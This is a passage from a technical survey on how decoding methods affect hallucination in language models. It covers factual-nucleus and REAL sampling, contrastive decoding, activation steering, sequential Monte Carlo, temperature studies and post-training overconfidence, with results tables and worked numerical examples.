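The decay factor λ shrinks the nucleus, and the lower bound ω stops it from shrinking too far. After each full stop, p goes back to its starting value. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, a sentence gets these cut-offs:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

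Suppose a model has to name a month partway through a sentence and assigns probabilities of 0.50 to May, 0.40 to June and 0.10 to July. Through the sixth token, the nucleus contains May and June. From the seventh token on, it contains only May, so the sampler always picks May, as greedy decoding would.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which continued thousands of true and false opening sentences. They counted the names in each continuation that were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article, and the continuations that a sentence from the article supported. Diversity is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same opening. The results for true openings show what each part of the formula does:

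| Decoding | Names not in the article (%) | Supported continuations (%) | Diversity | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9 | 12.9 | 0.05 | 33.1 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4 | 2.9 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| With decay, λ = 0.9 | 41.1 | 10.8 | 0.43 | 30.7 |
| With decay and reset | 41.5 | 10.3 | 0.52 | 10.3 |
| With decay, reset and ω = 0.3 | 42.1 | 10.1 | 0.55 | 7.1 |
| With decay, reset and ω = 0.7 | 46.2 | 5.0 | 0.78 | 1.2 |

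Decay alone brings the error rate close to that of greedy decoding but brings back most of the repetition. The reset removes about two thirds of that repetition and adds almost no errors. The lower bound makes the text more varied but increases errors. With a bound of 0.7, the text is about as varied as a random selection of Wikipedia articles, which scores 0.77 for variety, but the method keeps only about half of greedy decoding's advantage in error rate over nucleus sampling.

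The error measure is rough, because a name can be correct without appearing in the article. It correlated well (−0.77) with the judgement of one expert, who co-wrote the paper, and less well (−0.46) with the majority vote of three annotators.

Lowering p everywhere also reduces errors, so the fair comparison is with plain nucleus sampling at the same diversity. Lee and colleagues found fewer errors with their method. In a later test on another model, the method had an advantage only at settings that produce little diversity.

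### Predicting where a model is too uncertain

Position in the sentence is a crude sign of risk. Other rules set the cut-off from the next-token distribution itself. Typical sampling keeps the tokens whose improbability is closest to the average for that step. Eta sampling drops tokens below a probability threshold and lowers that threshold when entropy is high. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

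None of these rules can distinguish a missing fact from a choice among many acceptable continuations. A model that hasn't learned who wrote a film may spread its probability over twenty names, nearly all of them wrong. The distribution may have the same proportions at the start of a new sentence, where nearly any of twenty openings would be fine.

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *REAL Sampling*, separate the two cases by comparing models of different sizes. In a family of models trained on the same text, larger models usually have lower entropy. Where the entropy falls steeply with size, a still larger model would probably know the answer. Where it hardly falls, the next token is open by nature. Chang and colleagues extend the curve to an infinitely large model and treat its entropy as the uncertainty that no amount of learning would remove. The cut-off depends on the difference:

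p = exp(−(H_model − H_ideal) / T)

T is a setting that trades accuracy for variety. Suppose T is 2 and the model's entropy, using natural logarithms, is 3.0 for both the screenwriter's name and the start of the sentence. An ideal entropy of 0.5 for the name gives a cut-off of about 0.29, and an ideal entropy of 2.8 for the start of the sentence gives a cut-off of about 0.90.

Xiao and Wang drew a similar distinction with five models, but their penalty cancels out in a sampler. This cut-off, unlike their penalty, affects sampling because it changes how many tokens the sampler can choose from.

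Running every model in the family at each step would be slow, and the measured entropies are noisy. Chang and colleagues instead trained a model with 70 million parameters to predict the whole curve from the text so far. It added about 11% to the decoding time of a model a hundred times its size.

They also prove that no false token gets through at T = 1 under two assumptions. The true next tokens must be the most probable ones, with a total probability of g, and the ideal model must keep their proportions and give every other token zero probability. The actual model's entropy is the average of −log p(v) over all tokens. The false tokens are less probable, so this average is at least as high as the average over the true tokens alone, which is H_ideal − log g. The two entropies therefore differ by at least −log g, so the cut-off is at most g, which the true tokens reach on their own.

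The guarantee can also exclude true tokens. If two true tokens have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and four false ones have 0.1 each, the model's entropy is 1.61 and the ideal entropy is 0.64. The cut-off is 0.38, so the sampler always picks the first true token and never the second.

In tests on Pythia 6.9B, a small open model without post-training, REAL sampling beat nucleus sampling and the other truncation rules on a combined measure of factuality at equal diversity. The advantage was usually larger at settings with less diversity. Chang and colleagues point out that some of the diversity in sampled text consists of hallucinations, which makes it hard to improve factuality and diversity together.

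The human ratings are weaker evidence. Workers compared continuations of 100 openings from REAL sampling and from nucleus sampling with p = 0.6. They rated REAL more factual in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also preferred REAL for overall quality, 29.5% to 17%, and that difference was statistically significant. When REAL was combined with contrastive decoding, which subtracts a small model's scores from a large model's, workers rated it more factual than nucleus sampling in 35.5% of comparisons and less factual in 21.5%.

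### Falsehoods that the model finds probable

A cut-off can remove a false token only if the model ranks it low. Lee and colleagues motivate their method with a sentence they class as a fabrication, "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", which a model with 530 billion parameters produced under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so "Lutheran" would be in every nucleus. Lowering p would have made the sentence more likely by removing alternatives to "Lutheran".

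The same model, also under greedy decoding, generated the false claim that the film *The Best of Me* was based on a novel by Gayle Forman. The novel is actually by Nicholas Sparks, whose books are similar to Forman's. Even though greedy decoding is the narrowest possible cut-off, 20.9% of the names the model generated when continuing true openings did not appear in the relevant articles.

REAL sampling has the same limitation when a model is confident and wrong. The model's entropy is then low, and the ideal model's entropy is probably low as well. The difference is therefore close to zero and the cut-off close to 1, so the method leaves the distribution almost unchanged. The guarantee doesn't apply in this case, because it assumes that the most probable tokens are true.

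Lee and colleagues got a larger improvement from training. They continued training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, put the article's title in front of each sentence, and had the model learn only from the second half of each sentence. With ordinary nucleus sampling, the share of names missing from the article fell from 52.4% to 31.6%, lower than factual-nucleus sampling or greedy decoding achieved on the original model. Combining this training with factual-nucleus sampling reduced the share to 23.6%, though diversity fell to 0.38.

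### Contrasting two sets of probabilities

A sampler needs extra information to move a true token from second place to first. Several methods get this information by comparing two distributions, then favour the tokens whose probability differs most between them.

Context-aware decoding, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares the model's predictions with and without a source document. Each token v gets the score

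(1 + α) log p(v | source, question, text so far) − α log p(v | question, text so far)

and the sampler turns these scores back into probabilities. Suppose a biography gives a birthday in June, but the model still leans towards May. With α = 1 the probabilities change as follows:

| Month | Without the biography | With the biography | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
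| June | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| July | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The biography raised June's probability and lowered May's, and the formula amplifies both changes until June ranks first. Changing the temperature cannot do this because it preserves the tokens' ranking by probability.

Van der Poel and colleagues used nearly the same subtraction inside beam search, but only at high-entropy steps. Unlike Xiao and Wang's remedy, theirs can also be used in a sampler, because the subtracted term differs between candidate tokens. It still needs a source text, and if the biography gives the wrong month, the subtraction makes the model more likely to repeat that month.

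DoLa, which Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues also proposed in 2023, needs no source. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program can read next-token probabilities from an earlier layer as well as the last. DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises from the earlier layer to the last, on the assumption that later layers contribute more factual knowledge. A model asked for the capital of Washington State might give Seattle a probability of 0.25 at an earlier layer and 0.50 at the last, and Olympia 0.02 and 0.40. Seattle's probability has doubled and Olympia's has risen twentyfold, so DoLa strongly favours Olympia, the right answer. It would also favour a false answer if the later layers raised that answer's probability in the same way.

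Scoring tokens by ratios can also favour nonsense, since a token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has grown a thousandfold. DoLa and contrastive decoding therefore consider only tokens that already have a fairly high probability under the full model. This keeps the text fluent, but neither method can recover a true answer whose probability under that model is close to zero.

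Contrasting two versions of the input takes roughly twice the computation, because the model has to process both. Visual contrastive decoding, a method for images, compares predictions for a picture with those for a noisy copy. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method raised accuracy from 81.4% to 84.3% on questions about whether an object was in the picture, but that 51% of longer captions contained a false object with or without it.

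### Steering the model's internal state

Activation steering acts before the model computes token probabilities. It changes the activations, which are the numbers a model passes from layer to layer as it processes text. If these differ consistently between true and false answers, a program can store the average difference and add it to the activations while the model writes.

Yin and colleagues applied this to vision-language models in four steps:

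1. They gave the model pictures and questions, each once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, and recorded the activations of its attention heads, the components that decide how much weight each earlier token gets.
2. They sorted the questions into four groups by topic and averaged the differences within each group, which produced four "truthfulness" vectors.
3. They calculated another vector from the difference between clear and noisy pictures, to strengthen the model's use of the image.
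4. For each new question, the program picks the truthfulness vector of the most similar group. It adds this and the image vector to the heads where the differences were largest.

The vectors change the distribution that every decoder receives, so the method should work with any of them. Yin and colleagues tested it with three decoders on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. MMVP contains questions about visual details that such models often miss, and the MME score, out of 800, comes from yes-or-no questions. Each cell shows the result without and then with steering:

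| Decoder | MMVP accuracy (%) | MME score |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 2 | 29.7 → 55.1 | 605 → 655 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.7, T = 0.5 | 32.3 → 53.1 | 612 → 629 |
| Greedy | 30.3 → 54.3 | 605 → 660 |

Steering raised MMVP accuracy by more than 20 points under every decoder, while the decoders differed from one another by less than 3 points. The gain was somewhat smaller with sampling, especially on MME. The answers were very short, which gave the decoders little chance to differ, and beam search and greedy decoding had identical MME scores without steering. The table therefore shows little about long answers.

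The size of the gain also depends heavily on the model. On Qwen-VL, steering raised MMVP accuracy only from 41.0% to 43.3%. The share of captions with a false object fell from 51.0% to 30.8% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 47.4% to 43.2% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% for InternVL3. The steering strength needs tuning, since accuracy drops sharply when the added vectors are too large. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside developers who build on the leading commercial models can't use it.

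### Running several weighted samples

The remedies so far follow a single path. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several paths, as beam search does, but chooses among them at random. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models at a cost similar to that of beam search. The paths are called particles, and the program repeats three steps:

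1. Extend: it draws the next token of each particle at random.
2. Weight: it multiplies each particle's weight by a score for how well the new text meets some requirement.
3. Resample: it draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which copies promising texts and drops poor ones, and then makes the weights equal again.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the distribution that the particles approximate as

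g(y) = p(y) Φ(y) / Z

where Φ(y) is the product of the scores for the answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If Φ(y) is e^(−λu(y)), this is the distribution that would carry Xiao and Wang's penalty over to sampling, which a program can't sample from exactly.

The earlier two-token example shows how the particles avoid this problem. Token A had a probability of 0.5 and token B 0.3, and the penalty multiplied the weight of a text by 0.44 after A and by 0.87 after B. If five of eight particles have drawn A and three have drawn B, in line with those probabilities, the five have a total weight of 2.20 and the three have 2.61. The penalty therefore raises B's share of the total weight from 37.5% to 54%, the same as under the exact distribution.

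Other draws would give a different share, and using more particles improves the approximation. To return the most reliable answer, a program would still need a rule for choosing among the finished particles.

Sequential Monte Carlo also deals with requirements that a token-by-token filter handles badly. Lew and colleagues asked a model to continue "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer. A filter that blocks only tokens that already break the rule let the model begin "US infl", which has no good continuation because "inflation" is too long. With weighted particles, the model wrote "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

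Beam search with a large width returned only the word "no". That reply had a probability of about 1 in 125,000, but the search chose it for the same reason it chose the empty translations. Adding particles doesn't have this effect, because it brings the output closer to the intended distribution.

Resampling reduces variety. After several rounds, most particles may descend from the same early text and share any mistake in it. Lew and colleagues reduce the problem by resampling in a way that avoids duplicates. Many programs resample only when the weights have become very uneven. They measure unevenness by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. In the example it is 7.1 out of a possible 8, so such a program would probably not resample yet. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds random revisions after resampling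 to restore variety, and *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) shows that the effective sample size can be high even when separate ancestries have been lost.

Loula and colleagues tested the approach on writing data-analysis code and database queries, inferring goals, and designing molecules. With it, small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size. Checking partial texts also took only a fifth to a tenth as many particles as checking only finished ones. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same three steps to speed up generation, drawing tokens from a substitute distribution and using the weights to correct for the difference.

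In the experiments by Lew et al. and Loula et al., a program could check much of what it scored, such as the length of a word or whether code runs. The experiments don't measure factual errors. When there is no source to check an answer against, the program would have to score it with an uncertainty estimate or a trained probe, and the result could be no better than that score. A chat service would also face the same problems with compute and streaming as with beam search.

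### What an optimal sampler would need

Two theoretical papers from 2026 help explain why the score matters so much. Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, consider a program that draws several answers and succeeds if at least one passes a check. They look for the best sampling rule that keeps a minimum of variety and stays reasonably close to what the model finds plausible. At each step it has the form

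q(v) ∝ (p(v) e^(ηV(v)))^(1/T)

V(v) reflects how likely the text is to eventually pass the check if the next token is v, and η sets how much weight V gets. Without V, the rule sharpens or flattens the model's own distribution over whole answers. Ordinary temperature sampling approximates this.

Papagiannis and colleagues prove that the program can ignore V if an answer's success rises linearly with its average log-probability per token. If the relation is only approximately linear, they show that ignoring V lowers the success rate by at most twice the largest deviation from the line.

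This condition is very hard to meet for statements that are simply true or false. If one true answer and one false answer have the same average log-probability, the line must miss at least one of them by 0.5 or more. The bound is then 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Temperature may still work well in such cases, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

The experiments were on code, where running the program checks the answer. A chat model has no such test when asked for a stranger's birthday. With five attempts per problem on a set of basic Python tasks, a small Qwen model solved 36.7% with a tuned temperature and 54.5% with a learned estimate of V. For CodeLlama-7B the gain was smaller, from 26.0% to 30.3%.

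Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) show in *Task-Aware Calibration* that when a program has only the model's distribution over answers, the best rule is to correct that distribution using examples with known answers, then choose the answer with the lowest expected loss. In practice, they estimated the distribution from 20 samples per question.

In one of their tests, four models could answer SimpleQA questions or abstain, with a penalty for errors. The best of the other decoding methods scored between −0.11 and −0.01, depending on the model. With the correction, one model scored 0.03 and the other three scored 0.00, with no measurable variation between test runs. Abstaining scores zero, so those three models probably abstained on almost every question.

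## Whether sampling produces more hallucinations than deterministic decoding

Several remedies for hallucination make the sampler less random, on the assumption that randomness adds false statements. When people say that sampling makes hallucination worse, they may mean that sampled answers are false more often, or that false answers become harder to predict and catch. Either claim could be true without the other. Researchers have tested the first claim by comparing decoders, or by changing the temperature of a single sampler.

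### Older comparisons of decoders

Before chat models, most of the evidence favoured beam search. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, trained dialogue models on conversations in which one speaker could look things up in Wikipedia. They scored each reply by its word overlap with the Wikipedia passage that the human speaker had used, and called this Knowledge F1. They also measured overlap with the human's actual reply. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

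| Decoding | Knowledge F1, no retrieval | Knowledge F1, with retrieval | Overlap with human reply, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 17.6 | 27.8 | 22.8 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.3 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 13.6 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 14.4 | 19.9 | 20.2 |

Beam search scored best in every column. With retrieval, nucleus sampling at p = 0.3 produced replies that resembled the human ones almost as closely as beam search's did, but its Knowledge F1 was more than four points lower. Shuster and colleagues took this as a sign that nucleus sampling can stay fluent while hallucinating more.

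Knowledge F1 is an indirect measure of hallucination, because a reply that states a different true fact also scores low. Across nine models, it had a correlation of −0.95 with the rate of hallucination judged by human raters, but the raters compared models, not decoders. Retrieval also mattered more than the choice of decoder, since even the worst decoder with retrieval scored higher than beam search without it.

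Greedy decoding also did better than nucleus sampling in Lee and colleagues' tests on open-ended text. In Wan and colleagues' dialogue tests, however, GPT2-small was more faithful with sampling, while T5-base was more faithful with beam search.

Shi and colleagues brought the comparison to a chat model. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat write biographies with 14 decoding methods and measured FActScore, the percentage of individual facts that were correct. These are eight of the results:

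| Method | Random? | Correct facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | No | 47.8 |
| Diverse beam search | No | 47.3 |
| Eta sampling | Yes | 46.8 |
| Typical sampling | Yes | 46.6 |
| Temperature sampling | Yes | 45.1 |
| Nucleus sampling | Yes | 44.8 |
| Greedy | No | 44.7 |
| DoLa | No | 36.4 |

The researchers conclude that deterministic methods tend to hallucinate less, since the three best methods were all deterministic. But the eight deterministic methods and the six random ones have the same average score, 45.2%. DoLa lowers the deterministic average because it often failed to end its text properly with this model. Without DoLa, the deterministic average is 46.4%, just over one point higher than the random average.

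Greedy decoding did no better than temperature or nucleus sampling, while beam search beat all three by about three points. Because greedy decoding is also deterministic, beam search's advantage seems to come from comparing several candidate sequences rather than from avoiding randomness. However, a three-point difference on one small model is weak evidence.

The comparison may also overstate how well sampling performs, because sampling depends more on tuning for each task. When Shi and colleagues used one setting for all tasks, temperature sampling's average normalised score on the chat model fell by 3.9%, while beam search's fell only a little.

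The choice of decoder mattered less in larger models and after post-training. On school mathematics problems, the standard deviation across the 14 decoding methods was 23% of the average score for the 7-billion-parameter base model and 12% for the 70-billion-parameter one. For the chat versions, it was 6% and 2% respectively. These figures concern mathematics, but they suggest that results from small base models may overstate how much the decoder affects current chat models.

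### The largest test of temperature

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, designed the test for businesses that use models to answer questions about their documents. Across all runs, the models read about 171 billion tokens of documents and generated 1.1 billion tokens of output.

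A program fills a database with invented facts and uses templates to write documents from it. Every question therefore has a known answer, and no second model has to grade the replies. Some questions need one document and others need several. A third group asks about people or things that don't appear in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out. Any specific answer to a question in this third group counts as a fabrication.

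Combining models, document lengths and types of hardware gave 90 configurations. For each one, Roig compared temperature zero with the best of the three higher temperatures:

| Measure | Zero was best | A higher temperature was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Accuracy on one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Accuracy across several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
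| Least fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Roig concludes from the last row that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. The count doesn't support this, because it combines the results for three higher temperatures and compares them with zero alone. The higher temperatures gave the best result 48 times in total, an average of 16 each, while zero did so 42 times.

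We also can't conclude that temperature zero is clearly the best setting. If temperature made no difference and all four settings were equally noisy, zero would be best about 22 times out of 90. But the eight runs at zero mostly repeat the same answers, so luck on a question counts eight times instead of averaging out. Even if temperature had no effect, this would make zero the best setting unusually often, and also the worst. It could be best in nearly half of cases, close to the 47% observed for fabrication.

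The sizes of the differences are more informative than the number of wins. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models was over 70 points (97.4% versus 24.8%). A few models were more sensitive to temperature, including Llama 3.1 405B, whose gap was 7.9 points.

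Fabrication also depended far more on the model than on temperature. At 32,000 tokens, the fabrication rate at each model's best setting ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78.3% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. Choosing the settings with the least fabrication, rather than those with the highest overall accuracy, lowered the rate by less than one percentage point for 28 of the 35 models and by at most 3.5 points. These figures reflect the choice of hardware as well as temperature.

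A model's fabrication rate can differ by two percentage points between servers even at the same temperature. Qwen3 235B fabricated 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type, both at temperature zero. The discrepancy was larger for DeepSeek V3.1 on different types of hardware. Its fabrication rate rose with temperature from 6.4% to 8.4% on one type but was 14.4% at temperature zero on another, probably because the two sets of servers ran different versions of the same software.

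Temperature had a clearer effect on endless loops, which Roig counted as replies that ran into the maximum length. These are the percentages of such replies for four of the affected models:

| Model and length of documents | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
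| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

At 32,000 tokens, most models almost never looped at any temperature. The loops probably come from the self-reinforcing repetition that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2. A loop is a failure to answer, not a false statement, so it doesn't show that greedy decoding hallucinates more. But a developer who sets the temperature to zero to avoid errors may get useless replies more often with long documents.

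### Smaller recent tests

In Roig's test the facts were in the prompt, whereas Fan and colleagues tested what models say from memory. They asked about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming over three turns of conversation, and required the models to cite sources. A checking system then looked up the sources to see whether they existed and supported the claims. For programming, it looked for invented packages and functions. The hallucination rates, in per cent, were:

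| Model and temperature | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, T = 0 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 | 77.1 |
| GLM-4.7, T = 0.6 | 64.6 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 60.3 | 77.2 |
| GLM-4.7, T = 1 | 69.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, T = 0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, T = 1 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 25.2 | 59.6 |

The average hallucination rate changed by no more than 0.4 points, rising for one model and falling for the other. Each figure for law, research and medicine comes from at most 1,500 claims, so changes of two or three points in a single subject could easily be chance. By comparison, giving Claude Opus 4.5 web search cut its average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%.

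The questions were deliberately hard, so many of the errors were probably about things the models had never learned well. Temperature might matter more on easier questions, which the model can usually answer correctly but where it still gives some probability to a wrong answer.

Fan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *Communications Medicine*, which used clinical prompts designed to induce hallucinations. According to Fan and colleagues' summary, setting the temperature to zero didn't significantly reduce hallucination, though there could still be an effect too small for the study to detect.

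Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1-nano adapt 25 invented CVs to job advertisements and counted errors such as claiming experience with software before its release. Without safeguards, the average number of errors per CV fell from 2.48 at temperature zero to 1.80 at temperature 1. With safeguards, it rose from 0.12 to 0.24, or three more errors across all 25 CVs. The number of errors varied so much between CVs that neither change is reliable.

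### Temperatures above 1

All these tests stop at a temperature of 1, but the clearest reports of harm come from higher settings. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used a language model to simulate shoppers choosing between brands, and found that the model's responses became erratic and nonsensical above 1.8. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which used models to simulate people in business experiments, tried temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0 and warns that high settings often lead to hallucinations.

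The size of the vocabulary helps explain why output can break down at high temperatures. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 49,999 others. At a temperature of 1, the sampler picks the top token 99% of the time. At a temperature of 2, each probability becomes its square root before rescaling. The top token then has a weight of 0.995, and the others have about 0.00045 each, or 22.4 in total. The top token's probability falls to about 4%, so the sampler nearly always picks an unsuitable token. Real distributions are less even, and a nucleus cut-off applied before the temperature would remove most of these tokens, but the example shows how quickly the combined probability of unlikely tokens can grow as the temperature rises.

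Higher temperature therefore causes more hallucination over a wide enough range of temperatures, but this doesn't mean that lowering it from 1 to 0 will help much.

### Why the average may barely change

Greedy decoding is not necessarily more accurate than sampling, even though it always picks the model's most likely answer. How much accuracy it gains depends on how much probability the model assigns to other answers and how often its most likely answer is right.

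Take a group of questions with two possible answers each, one of them right. The model gives its favourite answer a probability of a, and the favourite is right in a share r of the questions. Greedy decoding is right with probability r. Sampling is right if it draws a correct favourite or a correct alternative, so its accuracy is ar + (1 − a)(1 − r). The advantage of greedy decoding is

r − [ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)] = (1 − a)(2r − 1)

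For different models, this gives:

| Probability of favourite (a) | Favourite is right (r) | Advantage of greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 12 points |
| 0.95 | 95% | 4.5 points |
| 0.95 | 70% | 2 points |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 30% | −12 points |

In the first two rows, the model is well calibrated and greedy decoding clearly helps. Post-training tends to raise *a* and make the model overconfident, as in the third row, and both changes reduce the advantage of greedy decoding. Sampling is more accurate when the favourite is usually wrong, as it may be on questions that invite a common misconception. A benchmark that mixes these kinds of question could show almost no difference overall.

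This simple model covers short answers only, because in a long answer an early wrong token can change everything after it.

### The average rate and the variation between runs

Two decoders with the same average error rate can behave very differently for users. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly every time. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right answer on another 20 questions and to a wrong answer on the last 20.

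Suppose a model's most likely answer is right for 80 of 100 questions and wrong for the other 20. Greedy decoding gets those 20 wrong on every run. Sampling gets an average of 6 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 wrong, so both methods would have an average error rate of 20% on a benchmark.

With sampling, though, the errors can fall on any of 40 questions. Two runs differ on each of those questions 42% of the time, so about 17 of the 100 answers change between right and wrong from one run to the next. The total number of errors changes much less, usually staying between 14 and 26. The variation would be even harder to see on a larger benchmark, because the total varies proportionally less as the number of questions grows.

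*From Model Choice to Model Belief* estimates a nappy brand's market share in two ways: by counting the model's sampled choices and by using the model's probabilities directly. Across 1,000 runs at a temperature of 1, the two methods gave nearly the same average, but the standard deviation was much larger for the sampled choices.

If a developer starts a sampler's random number generator from the same seed each time, the sampler will nearly always return the same answer to the same prompt. Over many questions, it would still make as many errors as an ordinary sampler, so repeatability is not evidence of accuracy.

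Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about industrial use in *Toward Epistemic Stability*. At Trane Technologies, the heating and cooling manufacturer where they work, a deployed model interpreted abbreviations such as AHU (air handling unit) differently from one session to the next. They argue that a lower temperature can make answers more consistent but can't prevent errors caused by missing or outdated knowledge, though they didn't test this. They also argue that a system that diagnoses a fault correctly 95% of the time isn't stable enough if the same request can next produce a completely different, wrong explanation. An engineer can't tell from an average error rate of 5% whether that can happen.

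### An experiment that could settle the question

These recent tests compare sampling at various temperatures with greedy decoding, which follows a single path. None included beam search, so they can't show whether a current chat model would hallucinate less if it compared several paths. The evidence on that comes mainly from older models. It includes Shi and colleagues' biography test and the snowballing test on Llama-2-70B-chat, in which beam search did no better overall than greedy decoding.

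A better experiment would take several current open-weight chat models and give each the same questions under four procedures:

1. Sampling at the developer's recommended settings, with at least 20 runs per question.
2. Greedy decoding.
3. Beam search with a width of 5, with and without a correction for length.
4. Sampling five answers and returning the one that agrees best with the others.

Comparing sampling with greedy decoding would show the effect of randomness, and comparing greedy decoding with beam search would show the effect of keeping several candidate sequences. The fourth procedure would control for the extra computation that beam search uses.

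Some questions should come with documents and some without, and some should have no answer. For each question, the researchers should record the share of runs that contain a false statement, to report the variation as well as the average. They should also reword every question several times, because greedy decoding and beam search may look more consistent than they are if the wording never changes.

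The researchers would need to count correct statements, abstentions, loops and omissions as well as false statements. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* gives a medical example of an omission, in which a model asked for possible diagnoses at a low temperature may list the most probable ones and overlook rarer ones.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that only one of the two decoders gives the right answer on 10% of the questions. Researchers would then need about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in error rates, and nearly 8,000 to detect a difference of one point.

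Part of the work may need no new runs, because Roig ran every configuration eight times and plans to release the models' raw answers. Anyone could then count how often a model invents an answer in one run and declines to answer the same question in another, and check whether that happens more often as the temperature rises.

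## Whether a chat model's uncertainty still shows when it is guessing

An uncertainty penalty in beam search and a check for agreement between samples both depend on the model's output probabilities showing uncertainty when it is guessing. Post-training could remove that signal. If it raised the probability of "May 1" in the birthday example from 0.275 to 0.97 without teaching the model anything about the date, entropy would be close to zero and the penalty would have almost no effect. Five random samples would all give May 1 about 86% of the time, so the agreement check would usually fail to detect the guess too.

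### Errors given with near certainty

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for such guesses in five pairs of base and chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 22,267 short factual questions by greedy decoding. Just over half came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and the rest were quiz questions from TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95. One chat model named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a confidence of 0.992.

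Post-training multiplied the confident errors by between 10 and 35. The percentages in this table follow from the published counts:

| Model | Confident errors, base → chat | Wrong among confident answers, base → chat (%) | Wrong among all other answers, chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4 → 25 | 69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3 → 26 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 3 → 11 | 69 |
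| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3 → 11 | 66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4 → 23 | 78 |

The base models were about as accurate as their confidence implied, but the chat models' confidence was a much poorer guide to their accuracy. Two annotators checked 500 of the chat models' confident answers that had been marked wrong and confirmed that 493 were wrong.

But the damage is smaller than the multiples suggest. The chat models gave two to four times as many confident answers as the base models, and most of these were right. Their confidence also remained informative, since answers below the threshold were wrong far more often than those above it. Confident errors made up 5% to 16% of the chat models' errors.

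The exact multiples are also uncertain. A second set of counts in the same paper gives Qwen3-8B 92 confident errors before post-training and 924 after, which is 10 times as many, compared with 35 times in the first set. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after post-training in the first set but rises on both groups of questions in the second. Confident errors increase sharply in both sets, so the direction of the effect is clear.

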